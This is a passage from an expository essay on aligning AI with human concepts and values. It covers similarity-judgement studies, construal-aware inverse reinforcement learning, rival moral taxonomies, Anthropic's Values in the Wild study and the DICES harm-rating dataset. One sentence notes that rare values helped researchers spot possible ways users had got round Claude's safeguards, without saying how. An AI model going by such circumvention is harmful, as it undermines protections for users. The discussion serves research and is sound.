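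Language models can do a similar task from words alone. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 open-weight models which of two objects was more similar to a third, using 128 objects from THINGS. They then compared each model's overall arrangement of the objects with people's. Training a model to follow instructions was the strongest predictor of a close match. General ability predicted the match poorly among the top models, and some open models matched people better than GPT-5.4 did despite much lower scores on a standard reasoning test.

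FastText, a small program that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, also matched the crowd's arrangement notably well. This fits Nava and Wyart's finding that much of WordNet's broad structure shows up in which words occur together. If such a simple program can do this, a good match is weak evidence that a model understands the objects in any richer sense.

Pictures and words can also give different results for the same model. *Aligned Machine* (2026) compared people's similarity judgements with those of models that represent both. The models agreed with people on 59% to 64% of comparisons between pictures. They agreed less often on comparisons between texts, and some fell below 50%. The study used only 100 comparisons of each kind, so small differences between models mean little.

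### What the average leaves out

When Hebart and colleagues gave the same person the same three pictures twice, the answers matched 86% of the time. A model that gives everyone the same answer can match at most 68% of answers, so many of the disagreements between people are stable differences and not careless clicking. The 86% is probably a little high, because the repeat came only 16 to 20 questions later and some people may have remembered their first answer.

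The DeepMind teacher preserves some of this disagreement. Suppose that 60% of people pair the penguin with the sparrow and 40% pair it with the seal. The teacher and its students can learn this split, but it would look the same whether each person was unsure or two groups consistently disagreed. The students also can't learn that someone who paired the penguin with the seal would probably pair a puffin with the seal too. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that people's concepts may vary between individuals and cultures, and that their models don't take context into account.

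Researchers can adjust a pooled model for one person. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) starts with DreamSim, a model of many people's similarity judgements that describes each picture with 1,792 numbers. The paper keeps DreamSim fixed and gives each person a separate set of weights for those numbers, based on that person's judgements of 100 pictures. The properties are the same for everyone but the weights differ, which is close to Blumson's account of similarity. The adjusted model can't represent the judgements of someone who relies on a property DreamSim doesn't record.

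Even one person has no single similarity judgement to record. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites 1970s evidence that people's judgements change with context and with the order of comparison. A saddle looks nothing like a horse but often appears with one, so whether they belong together depends on the question. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* separates these kinds of similarity for 190 THINGS objects. The instructions in Levels told people they could judge by either meaning or appearance, so the answers mix the two. A designer who wants only one has to ask a narrower question, and that choice shapes the resulting categories much as a lexicographer's choices would.

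### Working out one person's concepts

Someone standing in a bike lane may not know it is one. An observer who assumes they do might conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* to argue that an AI system can't work out what people want without also working out how they see the situation. The same problem affects negotiation. In their later paper on concept alignment, Rane and colleagues describe young children who think a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. A child and an adult might both want equal shares and still disagree about whether they have them.

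The 2023 paper builds on inverse reinforcement learning, a method for working out what someone wants from what they do. The observer considers possible rewards *R*, meaning how much the person values each outcome, and asks how well each one explains the observed path *ζ*:

P(*R* | *ζ*) ∝ P(*ζ* | *R*) × P(*R*)

The usual version assumes that the person plans with an accurate picture of the world, apart from some random mistakes. Rane and colleagues add the person's construal, *C*, which is a simplified picture of how the world works, and infer both together:

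P(*R*, *C* | *ζ*) ∝ P(*ζ* | *R*, *C*) × P(*R*, *C*)

In their example, Alice wants coffee and can go to a bakery or a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. If she doesn't know that the building is unlocked, she will go to the restaurant even if she prefers the bakery.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose we watch Alice on three mornings. On the first, the bakery and the restaurant are both open to the street, and she goes to the bakery. On the other two, she is in a part of town where the bakery is inside a courtyard, and she goes to the restaurant. We start with no idea which she prefers or whether she knows about unlocked buildings, and we allow a 5% chance each morning that she does something unexpected.

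| Alice prefers | Knows about unlocked buildings | Chance of these three choices | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.002 | 0.25% |
| Bakery | No | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857 | 90.25% |
| Restaurant | Yes | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.045 | 4.75% |
| Restaurant | No | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.045 | 4.75% |

The usual method uses only the two "yes" rows and gives a 95% chance that Alice prefers the restaurant, because she went there twice. The joint method gives a 90.5% chance that she prefers the bakery. This result depends on the first morning, the only time she knew she could reach both places. Without that morning, the joint method would give only about a one in three chance that she prefers the bakery. That uncertainty is justified, because someone who doesn't know the way to the bakery behaves just like someone who doesn't want to go.

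Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much worse a system can do if it ignores the person's construal:

gap ≤ *γR*ₘₐₓ ÷ (1 − *γ*)² × *D*

*R*ₘₐₓ is the largest possible reward or penalty, and *D* measures how far the person's expectations differ from what really happens. The discount rate, *γ*, lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when later rewards count for more. If *γ* rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the multiplier *γ* ÷ (1 − *γ*)² rises from 90 to 9,900. This shows how large the error could become in long-term planning, but not how large it usually is.

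### The experiment with notches

Rane and colleagues tested both methods on simulated people walking through simple mazes towards a pink or a yellow goal. Blue blocks stood in the way, but some had light blue notches that people could walk through. Some of the simulated people understood the notches and others treated each block as solid. In the hardest case, the person preferred the pink goal but could reach it without using a notch in only one of three mazes. The usual method assigned high confidence to yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred pink.

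The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked which goal each walker preferred and whether the walker knew about the notches. In the hardest case, 70% correctly named the preferred goal, and 98% or 99% did in the other three. The joint method's answers about preferences correlated with people's at 0.970, compared with 0.757 for the usual method.

Those correlations rest on only four cases, so the 70% is more informative. It shows that most people can take a walker's ignorance into account after instructions explain that some walkers might not notice the notches and might therefore think a goal is out of reach. The experiment doesn't show how many people would have thought of that explanation themselves.

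The notches also make the problem simpler than many disagreements about concepts. A walker who treats a notched block as solid is wrong about the maze, and Alice is wrong about the door. Both are arguably missing a fact, not using a different concept. But a Mandarin speaker who uses one word for jars and bottles isn't missing a fact, and neither is a cook who calls a tomato a vegetable. To handle these cases, the observer would need construals that divide the world differently, as well as simplified ones. People may not even agree that there is a fact to miss when the disputed word is "fair" or "harm".

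Rane and colleagues' practical examples mostly involve people who lack facts, and the method could do a lot of good in such cases. If people don't apply for government aid because they have never heard of it, a system shouldn't infer that they don't want it. But a system that infers ignorance too readily could make the opposite mistake and treat a real choice as a lack of information. In the example with Alice, whether this happens depends on the starting probabilities, which someone has to set.

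Someone also has to list the possible construals. The researchers wrote theirs by hand and admit that such a simple list would be "clearly insufficient" in the real world, where there are countless features a person might miss. Alice may know that the building is unlocked but think it rude to walk through it. That explanation isn't in the table, so the calculation would still give a 90.25% chance that she prefers the bakery and doesn't know about the door. Rane and colleagues argue in a later paper that people keep their concepts aligned by talking to each other, and here a system could discover its mistake by asking Alice.

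## Who should choose the categories when they are moral or political?

Researchers who pool people's answers still have to decide what to ask about, and in morals and politics that decision is often disputed. Lists of values and harms are reference taxonomies too. A researcher who scores a chatbot's answers on "fairness", or a company that labels them "hateful", is using categories somebody chose and can record only what those categories cover.

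Many alignment researchers avoid writing such a list. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and instead use people's preferences, which can reduce a value to a choice between two options. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, likewise found that definitions were often shallow or missing. A preference doesn't show whether someone chose an answer because it was kinder, fairer or just shorter. A model trained on preferences will still favour some values over others, but those values are hard to dispute because nobody has written them down.

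### Five foundations, six or seven

According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a large body of research tests language models with moral foundations theory. The psychologists Haidt and Joseph first described this theory in 2004, proposing that people everywhere build their moralities on a few shared intuitions, which cultures weigh differently. The original five were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Some Brahmins in India, for example, think it immoral for a son to eat meat in the ten days after his father's death. The theory explains this as a concern for purity that Western cultures give less weight.

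*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) revised the list using surveys of 25 populations. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) It split fairness into equality, meaning equal treatment and equal shares, and proportionality, meaning rewards that match what people contribute. If two colleagues share a bonus and one did most of the work, people who care about fairness can still disagree about whether to split it equally or by effort.

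The split also changed a well-known finding about politics. With the first questionnaire, American liberals scored slightly higher than conservatives on fairness. PsyPost (2024) reports that with the revised one, liberals valued equality more and conservatives valued proportionality more. The old result depended partly on what the questionnaire counted as fairness.

Curry, Chesters and Van Lissa (2019), in *Mapping morality with a compass*, start from a different theory, morality-as-cooperation. It holds that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, and it takes its categories from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what others do. When two animals want the same food, for example, both can avoid a costly fight if they display their strength and the weaker one gives way. The theory therefore predicts that people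 will admire both bravery and deference, although the two look like opposites. It identifies seven such problems, each with its own category:

| Moral concern | Moral foundations, first version | Moral foundations, 2023 | Morality-as-cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not hurting people | Care | Care | – |
| Equal shares | Fairness | Equality | Fairness |
| Rewards that match contributions | Fairness | Proportionality | – |
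| Standing by one's group | Loyalty | Loyalty | Group |
| Respect for superiors | Authority | Authority | Deference |
| Avoiding contamination | Purity | Purity | – |
| Duties to relatives | – | – | Family |
| Returning favours | – | – | Reciprocity |
| Bravery | – | – | Heroism |
| Respect for property | – | – | Property |

A dash means that the list has no separate category for the concern. Curry and colleagues, for example, expect people's concern about harm to appear in all seven of their categories.

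Psychologists test such lists with factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. If the theory is right, the loyalty questions should form one group, the purity questions another, and so on. The evidence on the first moral foundations questionnaire is mixed. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* reports that the five groups did not emerge in a study of 27 countries, while *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* defends them with data from 30 societies. Curry and colleagues found that their seven categories fitted people's answers and the rival five did not. But according to *Validation of Morality as Cooperation Questionnaire in Turkey*, their questionnaire had fitted well only in the half that asks what is relevant to right and wrong, and not in the half that asks for moral judgements.

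Factor analysis can only group the questions that someone has asked. The first moral foundations questionnaire had none about returning favours, so reciprocity could not have emerged from it, however much people valued it. The list of foundations may change again. Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026), in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, plan to test whether loyalty should be split into loyalty to a group and loyalty to a country. That split would make seven foundations.

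The founders of moral foundations theory can accept this, because they have always insisted that morality has more than one part, without insisting on exactly five. A theory can reasonably leave the number open, but a researcher who scores a model has to choose one list.

### How the list changes a model's score

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave the revised questionnaire to ten Chinese and ten American language models. Each model rated 36 statements from 1 to 5, including one that children should learn to be loyal to their country. The researchers used cosine similarity to compare the ratings with those of 517 Chinese and 515 American people. All 20 models answered more like the Americans, with an average difference in similarity of 0.175.

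The researchers then removed one foundation at a time and measured the difference again. These are the results for three of them:

| Statements used | Lean towards the American respondents |
|---|---|
| All six foundations | 0.175 |
| Without care | 0.119 |
| Without loyalty | 0.190 |
| Without authority | 0.203 |

Removing the care statements reduced the lean by about a third. The models and the Americans rated care highest, while the Chinese respondents gave it average ratings. Haslett and colleagues suggest that this is partly because developers commonly train models to be harmless, and avoiding harm is much the same as care. A questionnaire based on morality-as-cooperation, which has no care category, might have shown a smaller lean, but the researchers did not test one. The lean is probably real, since it remained after every removal and appeared on questions from the World Values Survey,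 an international poll.

A different list of values can reveal different features of the models. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), models ranked the moral foundations in much the same order, with care/harm and fairness above the rest and purity often last. *Value Portrait* (2025) scored 44 models on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, and most scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction. Benevolence resembles care, but security and self-direction have no categories of their own among the foundations, so a researcher who used only the foundations could have missed both.

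The same problem arises when researchers look inside the model. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found separate directions for the moral foundations in models' representations, and concluded that models encode moral concepts much as people do. But the researchers were looking for those foundations, and a model with thousands of dimensions may also have directions for Curry's seven categories. As with WordNet, a fair test would compare the rival lists on the same texts.

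Researchers also sometimes mislabel the list they are using. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the revised questionnaire as covering fairness and liberty, and *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) says that it added liberty. Atari and colleagues' six foundations do not include liberty and replace fairness with two others. Someone who reads a model's proportionality score as a liberty score will draw the wrong conclusion, even if the model's answers are consistent.

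### A list built from conversations

Researchers can also collect examples of values first and make the categories afterwards. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, did this at Anthropic with the company's chatbot, Claude:

1. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answer depended on interpretation more than fact.
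2. A Claude model named the values that each answer expressed. If Claude had advised someone in a disappointing job to use it to learn new skills, for example, the value might be "professional growth". This produced 3,307 different values.
3. A program grouped similar values into 266 clusters, then into 26 larger ones and finally into five. The researchers edited the clusters' names and descriptions by hand.

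The five broadest categories were practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge), social, protective and personal. Practical and epistemic values made up more than half the total. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, "professionalism" in 22.9% and "transparency" in 17.4%. A researcher who had started from the moral foundations would have had no category for most of these values. The method also picked up rare values such as "dominance" and "amorality", which helped the researchers find possible ways users had got round Claude's safeguards.

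The list still depends on what the researchers counted as a value and how many clusters they made. They also had a Claude model judge Claude's own answers. Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Huang and colleagues note that many of the values fit those three aims. They take this as a sign that the training worked, but concede that Claude may be predisposed to see helpfulness. Human reviewers judged 98.8% of the extracted values accurate. That is reassuring, but they were checking proposed values, much like ImageNet's workers, who could accept a label they would never have chosen themselves.

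Even a perfect version of this list would describe the values Claude expresses, not the ones it should have. The psychologists' lists have the same limit. Even if people in every society valued purity, a critic could still argue that they ought to value it less.

### Who says that a conversation is harmful?

Companies use labels for harm to train and test chatbots, so these labels affect what a chatbot will say. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), most of them at Google, studied how much the labels depend on who assigns them. They used 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. They recruited 123 people in the United States to rate every conversation, and dropped 19 for careless work. Most such datasets have only three to five raters per conversation.

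The raters answered 16 questions in five categories: harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and violations of safety policy. The last category included promoting brands or celebrities. A single "yes" counted as that rater judging the conversation unsafe, so promoting a soft drink counted as much as inciting violence. "Unsafe" here therefore partly means "against company policy", though a chatbot's maker may have good reason to forbid both.

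Raters judged conversations safe just over 60% of the time and unsafe 33%, and were otherwise unsure. Experts in online safety also labelled each conversation, and their label differed from the raters' majority in 34% of cases. The experts said "unsafe" and the majority "safe" in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%.

Some groups of raters also agreed among themselves more than others did. By two measures, white raters agreed with one another most and multiracial raters least, though only 13 raters were multiracial. By a third measure, Latino raters agreed most. These measures track agreement within each group, not how often its members objected. Aroyo and colleagues conclude that some demographic characteristics influence people's views of safety more than others.

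An invented example shows what a majority label can hide. Suppose that 100 people rate a joke, and that 20% of a group of 70 object to it, compared with 80% of a group of 30. The last column shows how often a panel of five would call the joke harmful by majority vote, if a researcher drew the panel at random from a large population with the same views:

| Group | Raters | Objections | Panels of five that say "harmful" |
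|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 70 | 14 | 6% |
| Smaller group | 30 | 24 | 94% |
| Everyone | 100 | 38 | 28% |

If 38 of every 100 raters object, the majority label is "not harmful", even though four in five of the smaller group object. Hiring more raters from the same population would not help, because the label would become more consistent but reflect the smaller group's view less often. A mixed panel of five would choose "harmful" 28% of the time, while a panel of about a hundred would choose it less than 1% of the time.

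Giving the two groups equal weight would put the objections at exactly 50%, which would leave the label undecided. Someone would also have to decide which groups count. Aroyo and colleagues used age, gender and race, and acknowledge that they simplified these to make recruitment and analysis manageable. They published every rater's answer, which at least lets other researchers try different weights.

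### What "ground truth" could mean

Whether those 38 objections make the joke harmful depends partly on what makes any moral claim true, which philosophers dispute.

A moral realist thinks that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. On this view, the objections are evidence that the joke is harmful, and a vote can't make it harmless. The smaller group may have noticed something that the larger one missed, or it may be mistaken. Curry and colleagues quote Sterelny and Fraser, who hold that "moral facts are facts about cooperation". If they are right, research on cooperation could help show which list of values is correct. But members of a price-fixing cartel also cooperate, so a realist who takes this view has to explain whose cooperation counts.

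A relativist thinks that a moral claim is true or false only by the standards of some person or society. On this view, the label "harmful" is incomplete unless it specifies whose standards apply. The joke might be harmful by the smaller group's standards and harmless by the larger group's, and a dataset could correctly record both. The relativist still has to say which standards a chatbot should follow when both groups use it.

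Constructivists think that moral truths are the results of a suitable procedure, such as people reasoning together on fair terms. On this view, the raters' first reactions are only a starting point, and ground truth is whatever the procedure would lead them to accept. Constructivists disagree about which procedure is suitable, and researchers can rarely carry out an ideal one.

A dataset that keeps only the majority label omits evidence that a realist would want to weigh, the separate standards that matter to a relativist, and the disagreement that a constructivist would want people to discuss.

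### Candidates for authority

Experts can recognise dangers that other people miss, such as a confident medical answer that would injure someone who followed it. That may be why the experts in Aroyo and colleagues' study called so many more conversations unsafe than the majority did. But those experts worked for the company and wrote the guidelines for its raters, so they may just have applied its policy more strictly. Predicting the effects of an answer also takes different knowledge from weighing offence against free speech. The graduate students who judged ImageNet's category names had no special expertise in either.

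Some researchers now give part of this job to models. In *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025), three language models labelled the values at stake in moral dilemmas, and people settled only the forty or so cases in which the models failed to agree. This reduces the work people have to do, but models trained on similar text may agree because they share a bias. Ahmed and colleagues warn that relying on models as judges could close off other ways for people to contest the values built into AI.

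The case for letting majorities choose is that everyone counts equally and nobody needs credentials. But a pooled answer hides minorities, and it may also represent the group as a whole poorly. When Haslett and colleagues averaged Chinese respondents' ratings on the moral foundations questionnaire, the average was slightly closer to individual Americans' ratings than to individual Chinese people's. One likely reason is that the Chinese respondents differed more among themselves. A model aligned with that average would not reflect what most Chinese people think. Surveys also miss people. PsyPost reports that Atari and colleagues' survey covered only people educated enough to answer online.

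Another option is to ask the people whom a label describes or affects. They live with the consequences, and they may recognise insults that outsiders miss. Aroyo and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Goyal and others, in which African American and LGBTQ raters judged the toxicity of comments differently from raters in neither group. Models trained on the different ratings also performed differently, so the choice of raters can change what a model treats as toxic.

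But the people being classified shouldn't always make the final decision. Someone accused of fraud should be able to answer the charge, but not to redefine fraud. A group's advocates may also differ from its members, as the Census Bureau found when it tested who would choose "Middle Eastern or North African". It is therefore safer to ask a broad sample of a group's members than to ask its advocates.

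Public deliberation has an advantage over any survey, because people can hear one another's reasons, change their minds and reject the question. A participant who is asked whether a joke is "harmful" might reply that the list needs separate categories for insults and threats. Huang and colleagues mention an earlier project that trained a language model on public input. The main objection is that organisers choose the participants and the agenda, and can ignore the result. Thousands of Americans commented on the 2024 standards for race, for example, but the Census Bureau could still propose dropping the question from the 2030 census. Commenting is also a weak form of deliberation, because commenters don't have to answer one another.

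Researchers can also report a model's results under several taxonomies, so that readers can see which findings depend on the choice of taxonomy. This has become easier now that language models can apply the labels. *MoVa* (2025), for example, gives a language model short definitions of Curry's seven categories to classify text with.

In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) combined three lists of moral categories in one test. They wrote 140 moral statements and gave each a main label from Schwartz's values, plus labels from moral foundations theory and morality-as-cooperation where these applied. Then 35 people living in 22 countries sorted the statements from highest to lowest priority. Only eight statements could go in the top group, which prevented participants from rating everything as important.

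The people's rankings fell into three broad viewpoints, which the researchers named "empathic protection" (22 people), "civic decency" (8) and "liberty and accountability" (5). A majority standard would have kept only the first. Twelve language models ranked the same statements, and their average rankings correlated only weakly with even the closest human viewpoint (typically 0.14, at most 0.33). This may reflect the difficulty of ordering 140 statements at once as much as the models' values. When the researchers reworded the instructions for GPT-5.1, a model since superseded, its new ranking hardly matched its old one, with correlations of 0.10 and 0.30 at two settings.

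Someone still has to choose when there are several lists. Zheng and colleagues made Schwartz's values the main scheme and used the other two as supplements. All three came from academic psychology, and all the statements were in English. Having several lists also doesn't settle conflicts between them. A chatbot asked how to divide the bonus can explain both equality and proportionality and leave the decision to the colleagues, but a filter that checks the joke has to block it or let it through.
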